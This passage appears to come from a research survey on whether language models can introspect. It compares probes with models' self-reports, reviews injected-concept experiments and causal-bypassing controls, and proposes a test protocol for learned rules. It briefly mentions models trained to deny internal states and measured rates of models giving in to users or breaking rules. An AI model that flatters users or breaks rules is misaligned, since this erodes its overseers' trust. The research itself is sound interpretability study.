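They then split the model's representation of a concept into a part made up of a few of these word directions and a remainder. The word part accounted for 6 to 7 percent of the variance. In one test, the model had to think of an item from a category, such as a sport, and then name it. When the researchers swapped the word part for that of another sport, the new sport entered the model's top five answers in 59 percent of trials. An equally strong swap of the remainder did so in 5 percent.

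Some of this difference arises because the researchers chose the word directions for their effect on what the model says. The same directions' lack of effect on some other behaviour is more informative. After the model read a passage in Spanish, the researchers swapped the "Spanish" direction for the "French" one, and the model said that the passage was in French. Asked for a famous author who wrote in that language, it named Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez. But when asked to continue the passage, it wrote fluent Spanish. Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026), a shorter account of the same research, compares this to the way people speak grammatically without thinking about grammar.

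The test covered only eight passages, but the pattern was consistent. The model writes Spanish and names Spanish through partly different mechanisms, so finding a state that guides a behaviour doesn't settle whether the model can use that state to describe the behaviour.

A second test shows that asking a question can make information available. The model had to continue a passage with lines of the same length. It broke the lines at about the right place, so something in it kept track of their length, but no numbers appeared among the active word directions. When the researchers asked for the length of a line, numbers did appear, and the model answered 46. Swapping the directions for numbers in the forties with those for numbers in the sixties changed this answer to 65, but the same swap during the writing task didn't move the line breaks. A tester who looked at the model's activations only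 while it wrote might have concluded that it couldn't report the length.

The method finds only concepts that a single token can express, so it can miss reportable information that takes a phrase, such as a description of how the model did a task. When Claude Opus 4.5 worked out (4 + 17) × 2 + 7, the word directions for 21, 42 and 49 became active in that order. With this information the model could report its intermediate totals, but not how it had added 4 and 17.

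### What a probe can read and the answer leaves out

Where the information enters the network also mattered in a simpler task. Rubin, Timmel and colleagues (2026), in *A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection*, gave OLMo 3 32B nine numbered sentences, such as "The dog barks loudly." While the model read one of them, they added a vector to its activations at one layer. The vector was four times as long as a typical activation at that layer. They then asked the model which sentence they had altered. They also trained a probe on 288 labelled examples to identify that sentence from the model's activations just before it answered. Chance accuracy was 11.1 percent.

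| | Probe | Model's answer |
|---|---|---|
| Early in training, altered at layer 0 | 98.3% | 11.1% |
| Released model, altered at layer 0 | 99.1% | 89.6% |
| Released model, altered at layer 6 | 83.1% | 37.7% |

The version in the top row seems to have the information but be unable to report it. However, it had completed only about 0.15 percent of its first stage of training and may have been unable to answer any question in this form. Asking it which sentence mentions a dog would help test this.

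The released model could answer such questions, so comparing layers is more informative. Someone who altered only layer 6 would have concluded that the model is bad at this task, although it was right nearly nine times in ten when the change was made at layer 0. The probe also did worse at layer 6, so the change left a weaker trace there, but the model's accuracy fell much further than the probe's. This fits the idea that information has to arrive early to reach a report, but the support is weak because vectors of the same relative length may disturb the model by different amounts at different layers. Rubin and colleagues also chose layer 0 for their main results because it gave the best answers of the five layers they tried.

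The probe's success doesn't show that the model *learned* to represent the altered sentence. Before any training, when the network's weights were still random, the probe was already right 37.2 percent of the time, compared with 11.3 percent for a control probe trained on shuffled labels. The researchers also built three random networks of their own, doubled the strength of the change and left out the question. A probe identified the sentence 31.5 percent of the time right after the list and 21.5 percent of the time 256 tokens later.

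Attention mixes information from earlier tokens into later ones even when its weights are random, so a large disturbance leaves a trace. Blocking attention to the altered sentence removed the trace completely. The trace carries information, but an untrained network has no task to use it for, so the trace is not an internal task representation. Training made it much easier to read, raising the probe's score from 37.2 to 98.3 percent, but that doesn't establish that the model's later answers relied on what the probe found.

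This affects how to interpret *Open-Weight Masked Introspection* (Ferrara, 2026), which reports a wider gap between probes and answers. Ferrara altered the layer 16 activations of eight open models in some runs, left them unaltered in others, and asked the models each time whether anything had changed. Qwen2.5-7B and Mistral 7B supplied 11,216 usable pairs of altered and unaltered runs. For these two models, the answer in a randomly chosen altered run pointed more strongly to a change than the answer in a randomly chosen unaltered run 50.07 percent of the time, counting ties as half. Guessing gives 50 percent. The other six models did no better, but they supplied far fewer pairs.

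Qwen almost always said that nothing had changed, whereas Mistral, in a smaller test, reported a change in 95 percent of altered runs and 90 percent of unaltered ones. Counting only correct detections would have made Mistral look excellent.

A probe at layer 16 detected the change with 95.8 percent accuracy in Qwen and 75.0 percent in Mistral. In later layers, including Mistral's last, probes made no mistakes on 48 held-out examples, so the information didn't fade before the model answered. But because the change happened at layer 16, the information might have appeared too late for the model to use.

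Ferrara also trained a version of Qwen2.5-7B on 400 altered and 400 unaltered examples, and it then answered all 200 new tests correctly. Ferrara concludes that the fault lies on the path from the internal state to the report. The original model's answers did leave out information that was in its activations, but the training may have built a path that the original model never had. Rubin's random networks also show that a probe can detect a disturbance like this in a model that has learned very little. A model that can do a task has had to learn to use information about the task, but it has had no such reason to learn to detect that a researcher has replaced part of its activations.

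### Answers that hide what the model has worked out

In one part of Ferrara's study, Qwen2.5-7B answered in all 190 usable runs that nothing had changed, but its stated confidence averaged 0.86 when its activations had not been changed and 0.62 when they had. The change might have made it less confident about any answer, so the lower number doesn't show that it detected the change. This was the clearest such result among the eight models. Still, recording only its yes-or-no answers would have missed the difference in stated confidence.

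Yes-or-no answers can hide a great deal more than this. Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026), in *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer*, asked Qwen3-0.6B whether 1,200 conclusions followed from their premises. Half of them did, and the model answered YES every time. When the choice is between these two words, the model answers YES if

m = score(YES) − score(NO)

is greater than 0. For this model m was always positive, but it was usually larger for valid conclusions. In a random pair of one valid and one invalid conclusion, the valid one had the larger m 89 percent of the time, and a probe ranked such pairs correctly 96 percent of the time. Most of what the probe could read had therefore reached the model's final scores, and the model lost it only at the last moment, by comparing m with the wrong number.

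The researchers used arguments of other forms to set a higher threshold, which raised the accuracy of the answers from 50 to 81 percent. Putting four worked examples in the prompt raised it to 82 percent, mostly by lowering m so that 0 became a sensible threshold.

Comparing the probe with m helps locate a failure. If both can separate the cases but the answers can't, the problem is the threshold, and a better prompt may be enough. If the probe can separate the cases and m can't, the information isn't reaching the output, which is a failure of access. If neither can, the model may lack the information or the probe may be too weak to find it. Villuri and colleagues found an example of this last case in a task about following directions on a grid. On long paths, m ranked the answers correctly 54 percent of the time and a probe 58 percent, so a better prompt could have recovered little. They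 tested reasoning rather than self-reports, but the same comparison would work for any yes-or-no question about a model's own behaviour.

A model that answers freely can also fail by giving no answer the grader can use. The larger Qwen3-8B wrote neither YES nor NO in 113 of the 1,200 cases, and its accuracy was 84.8 percent. Using its scores directly, with an adjusted threshold, raised accuracy to 94.2 percent. In Ferrara's study, the smallest model gave a usable report only about one time in seven.

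A model may also fail to produce a word that it seems to have learned. *Knowing Without Naming* gave six open models the definitions of 1,503 English and 903 Chinese words. When a model had failed to name a word in 21 attempts, the researchers gave it the first letter. In English, the success rate was 62 percent with this hint, 11 percent when the model simply tried again, and 5 percent with a wrong letter. For example, Qwen2.5-72B kept answering "isolationism" when the word was "unilateralism", but it answered correctly in 20 out of 20 tries when given the letter u.

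The letter may have helped the models search for a word that fits the definition, rather than recall one they had already partly retrieved. The experiment can't fully separate these explanations. In either case, the models had most of what they needed to produce the word, and their 21 failures didn't show this. A model asked to name a rule might fail at the same point. Hints are riskier in that case, because they can give the rule away.

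The models were also poor at predicting whether they would succeed. Before trying to name a word, they rated from 0 to 100 how confident they were that they could pick it out of four options. These ratings didn't predict whether the models would name the word. A probe of their activations did to some extent, and so did the probability that a model gave to the word "Yes" when the researchers asked the same question in yes-or-no form. The models' output scores therefore contained information that their written ratings left out. The question was about recognising the word rather than naming it, which may partly explain the poor ratings. But the ratings were no better at predicting which of the unnamed words the models would recognise.

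The probe may just have picked up how hard the word was, since other models' failures were an even better guide than the probe. Its advantage therefore doesn't show that the models had knowledge about themselves that they failed to express.

The models could also reply that a word was on the tip of their tongue. They were about as likely to give this reply for words they couldn't recognise as for words they could, and how often they gave it depended mainly on who had made them, so it looks like a habit of speech. Among 14 models, the number of such replies in English ranged from 4 for Gemma 3 27B to 1,468 for Mistral 7B, while the number of words that a model recognised but couldn't name ranged only from 132 to 521. But the internal signals mostly didn't distinguish the two kinds of failure either, so in this case the reports may not have left out anything that researchers could have read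 from those signals.

### Models that have learned to say no

Some models decline to answer. Ferrara asked models which layer had changed, and in 967 of 1,184 altered runs they replied that they couldn't name one. This may be the best reply from a model that has no information about the change, but a model that could have guessed well might give the same reply.

Training can discourage a model from reporting what it detects. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (Macar, Yang and colleagues, 2026) repeats Lindsey's experiment on injected thoughts with Gemma 3 27B. The model detected 10.8 percent of the injected concepts and never reported one when there was none. The researchers suspected that training models to refuse some requests also teaches them to deny having thoughts. When they counteracted this learned refusal inside the network, detections rose to 63.8 percent and false alarms to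 7.3 percent. If the change had only made the model more willing to say yes, false alarms should have risen about as much as detections.

This greatly changes how much evidence a denial provides. In the formula for failed reports, *s* is now the detection rate and *g* the false alarm rate. A denial from the ordinary model multiplies the odds that there was no injection by 1 / (1 − 0.108), or about 1.12, so it provides almost no evidence. A denial from the altered model multiplies them by (1 − 0.073) / (1 − 0.638), or about 2.6.

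Even with the reluctance removed, the model failed to correctly name most of the concepts it detected. It both detected a concept and named it correctly in 24.1 percent of trials, which was fewer than four in ten of its detections. Detecting and naming also relied on largely different parts of the network. To test naming by itself, Macar and colleagues began the model's answer with a statement that it had detected a thought and let the model complete it. A model that names the right concept under these conditions has access to it, even if it denies noticing anything when asked.

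Training can also improve such reports. Before its training as an assistant, Gemma claimed to detect a thought about 40 percent of the time, whether or not there was one. In another model, whose developers had published versions from each stage of training, the ability to tell the difference appeared when the model learned from pairs of better and worse answers. The training that makes a model deny detecting thoughts too often may therefore also make its occasional positive reports more informative.

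*Latent Introspection* (Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues, 2026) describes a model whose denial of an injected concept takes shape only at the very end of the network. The researchers injected a concept into a 64-layer Qwen model while it processed the first part of a conversation, then stopped the injection and asked the model about it. The model gave "yes" a probability of 0.3 percent after an injection and 0.2 percent without one. But when they read the layers before the output with the logit lens, the probability of "yes" after an injection approached 100 percent around layers 58 to 62, then fell sharply in the last two or three layers.

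This pattern looks like a learned denial, although the experiment doesn't trace it to any particular training. Injections also changed the model's answers to some unrelated questions that it often gets wrong, such as whether snakes have eyelids, so part of the effect may be a general loss of certainty rather than detection of a concept. But the model also picked the injected concept from a list of nine at a rate well above chance, which a loss of certainty alone wouldn't explain.

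When Pearson-Vogel and colleagues added a document to the prompt explaining how a model might detect injections, Qwen's probability of answering "yes" rose to 39.9 percent after an injection but was only 0.8 percent without one. The same document lowered Llama 3.3 70B's accuracy from 75.2 percent to 37.9 percent, where guessing would give 50 percent. A tester who used the same prompt for both models would therefore conclude that one of them can't detect injections, Llama if the prompt included the document and Qwen if it didn't.

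## Testing whether a self-report comes from the model's own states

A model that reports something correctly about itself may have drawn on the state it describes, but it may also have repeated something from its training, worked the answer out from the prompt, or read its own earlier output. No single experiment rules out all of these alternatives, so the strength of a positive result depends on which ones the experiment's comparison excludes.

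Lindsey counts a report as introspective awareness only if it is accurate, is grounded in the state it describes, and meets two further criteria:

- *Internality.* The state's influence on the report runs inside the network and not through text the model has already written. A model that keeps steering the conversation towards one subject may recognise its obsession after a few sentences, but so would anyone reading them.
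- *Metacognitive representation.* The model registers the fact about its state before or while it reports it, and doesn't just turn the state into a word.

Suppose a researcher stimulates a model so that it tends to say "love", then asks what it is thinking about. The question leads the model to begin "I am thinking about", and the stimulation makes it finish with "love". The answer is accurate and depends on the internal state, but the model gave it without first recognising that state. Lindsey therefore asks the model whether it notices an injected thought. Stimulating the model to say "love" doesn't by itself make it say "yes", so a correct "yes" is indirect evidence of a metacognitive representation, although Lindsey did not find that representation.

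### Noticing an injected concept

For the systematic version of the experiment, Lindsey chose 50 words at random. The vector for each word was the model's activation on the prompt "Tell me about [word]" minus its average activation for other words. Lindsey told the model in the prompt that researchers could inject thoughts and that some trials were controls. A response counted as a success only if it was coherent, reported an injection before mentioning the concept, and named the right concept. By this standard, Claude Opus 4.1 succeeded about a fifth of the time. It gave no false alarms in 100 control trials, though its true false-alarm rate could be as high as about 3 percent.

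The rule about order excludes self-reports that a model bases on text it has already written rather than on its internal states. In one response, the model denied noticing anything, then wrote "amphitheaters" where the word made no sense. It commented that this was odd and changed its answer to yes, based on the word in its own text.

Lindsey also tested whether an injection just makes a model more likely to say yes, by injecting the same vectors while asking unrelated questions whose answer is no. The model didn't say yes more often. It also noticed random vectors less often than concept vectors, detecting only 9 in 100 even at a much greater strength, so the size of the disturbance doesn't explain most of the detections.

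Control questions closer to the original one gave weaker evidence of introspection. *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic* (Lederman and Mahowald, 2026) repeated the experiment with 821 concepts on two large open models, Qwen3-235B and Llama 3.1 405B. Qwen reported between 4 and 54 percent of injections, depending on the layer, and none in 30 control trials. But when asked whether *another* model had received an injection, Qwen answered yes at many layers about as often as it did when asked about itself, so its detections at those layers are poor evidence of introspection.

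At other layers, Qwen said yes more often about itself. But at one of these settings, in 29 percent of trials it also said it felt as though it had hands, and in 16 percent of coherent answers it said Donald Trump was injecting thoughts into a cow. These rates were below its detection rate at the same layers, so some detection remains after allowing for this bias toward saying yes. Lederman and Mahowald also asked plain unrelated questions, as Lindsey did, and found little bias, but such controls can miss a bias that appears only when a question resembles the test question.

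### Noticing a disturbance without knowing what it is

When Qwen reported an injection but named the wrong concept, it said "apple" in 74.8 percent of 4,733 cases. Llama's most common wrong answer was also "apple". The models' wrong answers were mostly common, concrete and pleasant words, rather than words that resembled the injected concept. If the models had partial access to the concept, their mistakes should have resembled it, as "river" resembles "ocean".

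Lederman and Mahowald then looked for ways to change detection without changing naming, or the reverse. When they put the injected word into the conversation beforehand, as if the model had said it, Qwen named the word correctly up to 17.7 percentage points more often and detected the injection up to 11.4 points more often. When they stopped the injection at the end of the prompt, detection hardly changed, but Qwen mentioned the concept much less often after injections in later layers. Wrong names appeared about 12 words into the answer, while correct ones took up to 43 words on average.

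They conclude that the model detects that something is unusual but not what it is. On this account, the correct name comes later, because the continuing injection pushes the model towards the word, as in the example of "love". This fits the results for the later layers well. At layers 20 to 40, however, stopping the injection made no clear difference to how often Qwen mentioned the concept, and these include the layers where its detections were most specific to itself. Something else must explain the correct names there. Lederman and Mahowald point out that an injection can have lasting effects that the model doesn't recognise, which may be the explanation.

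How often the model detects a concept depends on the concept, even if its report doesn't identify it. In *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness*, Macar and colleagues found that Gemma 3 27B detected "trees" 97 percent of the time but never detected "monuments."

### What the model is detecting

In Lindsey's experiment, "my activations were altered" and "something is unusual" are true on the same trials. In *Can LLMs Introspect?*, Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel separated the two claims by adding trials in which they left the model's activations alone but told it in the prompt that it was obsessed with a concept. Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen3-32B had both detected real injections with few false alarms, but they often reported an injected thought on these added trials too.

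That mistake is understandable, since the prompt was written to suggest a thought to the model, and the only other answer available was that nothing had happened. But the models did no better when they could also answer that someone had manipulated the text. Llama performed near chance and mostly reported an injection, while Qwen mostly answered that nothing had happened. Their success on the original test may therefore reflect sensitivity to anything irregular.

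A model that detects an irregularity in its processing has responded to an internal state, even if it can't identify where the irregularity came from. Singh and colleagues accept that a system could monitor its states without identifying their source, but they require it to have a representation *about* another representation. They would not call it monitoring if a program printed "my activations were altered" whenever the activations exceeded a certain size, even if the program were perfectly accurate. Such a program and a real monitor could give identical answers, so researchers have to examine the internal processing to tell them apart.

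Macar and colleagues first tested whether Gemma reports detecting some concept vectors simply because they point in a direction d that favours the answer "yes". If the model answered yes to a vector v whenever d · v exceeded some positive threshold, it could not also answer yes to −v, because d · (−v) would be negative. The researchers took pairs of concepts that Gemma usually detected and injected the difference between the two vectors in both directions. Gemma detected the injection in both directions for 23.3 percent of 1,000 pairs, so a single direction can't explain all its detections.

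They then traced part of the mechanism. Gemma has "gate" features that promote the answer "no". These are most active when there is no injection and less active when a vector disturbs the model in either direction. Hundreds of thousands of features between the injection and the gates respond weakly to particular disturbances and suppress the gates. When the researchers reset the main gates to their normal activity during an injection, detection fell from 39.5 to 10.1 percent. Naming, which they again tested by starting the model's answer for it, fell only from 57.7 to 46.2 percent.

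This mechanism is more elaborate than checking one number against a threshold, but it may not be fundamentally different. Many detectors jointly switch off a default "no", which could happen without the model representing that its state has changed. The mechanism does show that the reports depend on internal activity and are not just something the model learned to say about itself.

Zou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *A Mechanistic Study of Language Model Introspection*, designed a task in which a bias towards "yes" helps much less. The model sees ten labelled tokens, and the researchers inject a concept at one of them or at none. It must answer with a label or "none", and only its first output token counts, so it can't draw on text it has just written. Guessing among the ten positions would be right 10 percent of the time. These are averages over six sets of labels:

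| | Names the right position | Answers "none" when nothing was injected |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 54% | 89% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 44% | 63% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 66% | 88% |

The averages include some poor results. When the labels were digits in random order, Llama reported an injection in 87 percent of the trials without one. The researchers also used only the 300 concepts that each model had located best in earlier trials, so the results in the first column are better than they would be for ordinary concepts. But when the researchers injected random vectors of the same size, the results were below chance. The models also gave few correct positions when the concept's name was written into the text and nothing was injected, so an out-of-place word was not enough to explain their accuracy.

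Here too, separate components control whether the model reports a change and where it says the change occurred. One group of attention heads in the middle layers affects whether the model answers "none" or names a position, and one or two heads in a later layer help select the position. Zou and colleagues combined the first group's outputs from a run with an injection at one position with the later heads' outputs from a run with an injection at another. The models named the position from the later heads' run in 38 to 40 percent of trials, and the other position in only 3 to 5 percent. Because the text never changed, this is good evidence that the reported position is based on internal activity.

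A model that can locate a disturbance a researcher has added to its internal states may still be unable to describe a rule it has learned. The disturbance is artificial, and the model only has to answer with a single label. To describe a skill, the model would need access to the content of a state it normally uses.

### Correct reports that bypass the state

Changing a state and seeing whether the report changes looks like a direct test of grounding. Morris and Plunkett (2025), in *Tests of LLM introspection need to rule out causal bypassing*, explain how it can mislead. The experimenter hopes for the chain

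intervention → state → report,

but the intervention might affect the state and the report separately. The report would then be correct, and would change when the state changed, without depending on the state. They call this causal bypassing.

For example, training a model to take risks might also store the fact "I am risk-seeking". If the model then stopped taking risks, it would still describe itself as a risk-taker. A hint in a prompt might influence the model's answer and separately lead the model to mention the hint. The vector for "bread" might make a model report that it is thinking about bread simply because it makes the model talk about bread.

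This affects many of the positive results from fine-tuning. When GPT-4o reported the weights it had learned for Macbeth's choice of condos, it may have used stored facts about Macbeth's tastes rather than the state that drove the choices. Atkinson and colleagues found that the parts of a model used for choosing overlap with those used for reporting, which makes this less likely for their models but doesn't rule it out.

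Morris and Plunkett thought that Lindsey's question about *whether* there was an injection avoided the problem. A vector for capital letters has nothing to do with the idea of being injected, so it shouldn't directly cause a report of an injection. In the comments under *Tests of LLM introspection need to rule out causal bypassing*, a reader called Derek disagreed, imagining a playwright who will win $1,000 for working "aardvark" naturally into a play. In one scene, a surgeon stimulates a patient's brain and asks whether the patient notices anything. The playwright, who doesn't see any aardvarks, has the patient say yes and describe one. An injected concept could similarly incline a model to mention it, and answering yes is a convenient way to do so.

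Lindsey responded with a prompt that asked the model to talk about a concept of its choice if it noticed nothing. The model could then mention the word just as easily after answering "no," but Claude Opus 4.1 still detected 18 percent of injections in 50 trials. Macar and colleagues told models that they would lose credit for mentioning any concept, and the models still detected injections at moderate rates, with no false alarms. Derek's explanation may account for some of the positive answers, but it can't easily account for these.

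Lindsey also tested whether a model uses its earlier activations when it judges its own output. Lindsey wrote an out-of-place word, "bread", as the model's answer and asked whether the model had meant to say it. Claude Opus 4.1 called it an accident. When Lindsey also injected the vector for "bread" into the activations before that word, the model accepted the word as intended. The text was the same both times, so the model's judgment depended on something internal. That internal state might not have been a record of an intention, though, because a vector that made "bread" seem less surprising could have had the same effect.

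### Whether an outside observer would do as well

Testing whether a model has privileged access to its own states requires comparing it with an observer that lacks such access. If a simple classifier given only the input can predict a fact about the model's activations, the model's success at reporting that fact doesn't show that it read its activations.

Singh and colleagues applied this test to an experiment by Li Ji-An and colleagues, who took one number from a model's activations for each sentence and labeled the sentence high or low. After seeing labeled examples, the model could classify new sentences well above chance. But a classifier that saw only the sentences' initial word vectors, before any layer had processed them, did as well or better. Singh and colleagues also replaced the number with one that had no connection to the sentences' meaning, and the model's accuracy fell almost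 to what it could get by always giving the more common label. In the original experiment, the model had probably classified the sentences by their meaning rather than by reading its own activations.

They found the same in a test of whether models can report how strongly they hold conflicting beliefs. Suppose a prompt contains evidence that the capital of France is Rome. Llama 3 70B had to choose which of three categories described how strongly it believed the prompt's answer, and it was right 54 percent of the time. A classifier that saw only the names "France" and "Rome" was right 55 percent of the time.

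The comparison can also use another language model as the observer. In *Looking Inward* (2024), Binder and colleagues trained a model to predict its own behaviour in hypothetical situations, and trained a stronger model on the same facts about the first one. The first model still predicted its own behaviour better than the stronger model did. They then changed the first model's behaviour with further training that included no self-predictions, and its predictions followed the new behaviour, which memorised facts about its old behaviour can't explain.

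A model could pass both tests by silently working out its answer and then describing it. This is a kind of privileged access, because the observer can't run the same process, but the description needn't reveal how the model reached the answer. Claude 3.5 Haiku could correctly predict that it would answer "95" without being able to tell that it estimates sums.

*Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language* (Song, Hu and Mahowald, 2025) tested whether models can report their own knowledge of grammar. The researchers used pairs of sentences that differ in one feature, such as "The dogs bark" and "The dogs barks". The probabilities a model gives to the two sentences show which one it favours, without asking it. The researchers compared these probabilities with the model's answers to questions such as whether a sentence is grammatically correct. If a model has privileged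 access to its own knowledge, its answers should match its own probabilities better than they match those of a very similar model. The researchers found no evidence of this. The models could often answer correctly, but they could do so using general knowledge of English.

Training can produce better descriptions of what goes on inside a model. Li, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, trained models on tens of thousands of explanations that researchers had obtained by other means. In one task, the model had to predict what would happen to an answer if someone replaced part of the activations. In another, it had to predict what would happen if someone removed a hint from a multiple-choice question. The table shows how often the predictions were exactly right:

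| Task and model explained | Explained by itself | Explained by the other model |
|---|---|---|
| Replaced activations, Qwen3-8B | 64% | 54% |
| Replaced activations, Llama 3.1 8B | 49% | 42% |
| Removed hint, Qwen3-8B | 63% | 15% |
| Removed hint, Llama 3.1 8B | 18% | 33% |

The last row is evidence against privileged access, because Qwen explained Llama better than Llama explained itself. Li and colleagues reply that Llama is a poor explainer in general and that each model still explained itself better than it explained the other. Averaging the two models' results accounts for Llama's weakness. The models were right about themselves 40 percent of the time and about each other 24 percent of the time, so a model does seem to have an advantage in explaining itself, but a more capable observer can overcome it.

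The advantage may not come from reading activations. In the first task, the researchers gave the explainer the replacement activation as input. When they left it out, Qwen's accuracy in explaining itself fell only from 64 to 60 percent, which was still higher than Llama's accuracy with the activation. Much of the information Qwen needed must have been available from the text and its own weights.

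A closely related model can share this advantage. In a third task, explainer models described what various directions in Llama 3.1 8B's activations respond to, and Llama 3 8B did about as well as Llama 3.1 8B itself. A Llama model almost nine times as large did worse, but improved greatly when the researchers first trained it to translate the smaller model's activations into its own. A model may therefore be good at explaining itself mainly because its activations are already in a form it can use.

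### Predicting how often a model will do something

Blandfort and Pawar used nine sets of tests to measure how often twelve models did things such as giving in to a user or breaking a rule. They then asked the models to predict these rates under various conditions, for example for questions in different school subjects. The correlations between predicted and actual rates were low:

| Source of the prediction | Correlation |
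|---|---|
| The model, about itself, from a description of the situation | 0.04 |
| The model, about itself, after seeing the exact test items | 0.24 |
| The model, about "capable AI agents in general", after seeing the items | 0.28 |
| Other models, about themselves, after seeing the items | 0.35 |
| Other models' actual behaviour | 0.53 |

Showing models the items improved their answers, but asking them about their own behaviour instead of asking the general question did not. The general question scored 0.28 and the question about the model itself scored 0.24. This difference is too small to show that the general question works better, but it gives no sign that a model has special knowledge of its own behaviour. When Blandfort and Pawar compared each model's answers with every model's behaviour, the answers fitted the model's own behaviour (0.27) only slightly better than the other models'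 behaviour (0.25).

If all models behaved alike, there would be nothing individual to know. Blandfort and Pawar therefore estimated how much of the reliable variation in a model's behaviour was its own, using the formula

1 − (r / c)²,

where r is the correlation between the model's behaviour and the average of the others', and c is the highest correlation that measurement noise allows. If r is 0.6 and c is 0.9, for example, about 56 percent of the variation is specific to the model. The actual figures ran from about 4 percent for knowledge questions to about 97 percent for some tasks in which models act as agents. On many of the tests there was plenty that a model could have known about itself.

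The model may still have a little self-knowledge. After controlling for the other models' behaviour, predictions based on the exact items still correlated at 0.12 with the model's own behaviour, although this could also be because it read the items differently from the others.

These results concern rates of behaviour over many conversations, not the steps of a skill, and a model may not represent such rates at all. The result of 0.04 is therefore weak evidence about whether a model could describe a rule it is using to sort strings. But asking about AI systems in general and asking other models are useful controls for both kinds of question.

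### A worked protocol for one learned rule

Nobody has yet put all of these tests together for a single skill. A tester could do so with the string-sorting task, using a rule drawn at random from a list of 20 so that a blind guess would be right 5 percent of the time. Suppose the draw gives "True if the string ends with 'sharp'". The tester fine-tunes a model on labelled strings without ever stating the rule, and trains a second copy of the same model on "True if the string *begins* with 'sharp'". The test then has six steps:

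1. *Confirm the skill.* The model labels 100 new strings, half of them True, including some with altered spelling or capital letters. If it gets only 60 right, there is little skill for it to describe.
2. *Identify the rule in use.* The tester adds strings on which plausible rules disagree, such as "dog sharp 4 cat lizard". If the model labels this and similar strings True, it is probably checking whether "sharp" occurs anywhere, and "contains 'sharp'" becomes the correct answer for the rest of the test.
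3. *Match the cues.* The question comes with an unlabelled string in the format used for training, so that the model has the same cues as when it sorts. The prompt contains no labelled strings, and none of the model's own answers, because any good reader could work out the rule from those.
4. *Vary the answer format.* The model states the rule freely, picks it from a list in random order, and judges each candidate rule separately. The tester also compares the probabilities it gives to complete sentences that state the different rules.
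5. *Add the controls.* The tester puts the same questions to the model as it was before training and to an unrelated model. The trained model also has to say what rule an AI system would probably learn from strings of this kind.
6. *Intervene.* The tester changes the state that carries the rule, then checks both the sorting and the report.

The fourth step matters because answering a question about a rule takes abilities that applying the rule doesn't. *Auxiliary task demands mask the capabilities of smaller language models* (2024) compares asking models about grammar with directly comparing the probabilities they give to sentences, and supports the view that comparing probabilities can reveal knowledge that questions don't. If the model fails to state the rule but reliably gives the right sentence the highest probability, the failure probably comes from how it answers.

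Suppose that in the fifth step the trained model states the right rule in 60 of 100 attempts, and the untrained and unrelated models do so in about 5. The prompt and common sense can't explain that difference, so the information must have come from the training. If the trained model does equally well when asked about AI systems in general, it has the information but may not connect it with itself. The tester should also show the unrelated model 50 of the trained model's labelled strings and ask for the rule. This checks that the rule can be put into words and that the grader accepts a correct answer. It isn't a fair comparison with the trained model's self-report, because the trained model sees no labels.

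All of this is compatible with a stored fact that plays no part in the sorting, which is why the sixth step is needed. The tester can average each copy's activations over many strings, with equal numbers of True and False answers, and subtract one average from the other. This should cancel most of the information about individual answers and leave the difference between the rules. If adding the resulting vector to the first copy makes it sort new strings by how they begin, the tester has found a state that helps to determine the rule. With the vector still in place, the tester asks for the rule again:

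| | Report changes to "begins with" | Report stays at "ends with" |
|---|---|---|
| Sorting changes | The report probably draws on this state, if the tester can rule out bypassing | The report has another source, such as a stored fact |
| Sorting doesn't change | The vector affects only the report | The vector is too weak, or in the wrong place |

The two rules share the word "sharp" so that the vector can't succeed just by making the model say a new word. The vector could still push the model towards the word "begins". The tester can check this by asking, with the vector in place, whether a full stop comes at the beginning or the end of a sentence. If the model answers "the beginning", the change in its report is probably causal bypassing. Random vectors of the same length should change neither the sorting nor the report in this way.

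The tester should also repeat the last step with different worked examples in the prompt. These examples show the model how to answer such questions about other rules. *Counterfactual Self-Reports Are Not Well-Posed* (2026) found in three open models that changing the examples changed which mechanism the model reported, even though the intervention stayed the same. If that happens here, the change from "ends with" to "begins with" may be due more to the examples than to the altered state.
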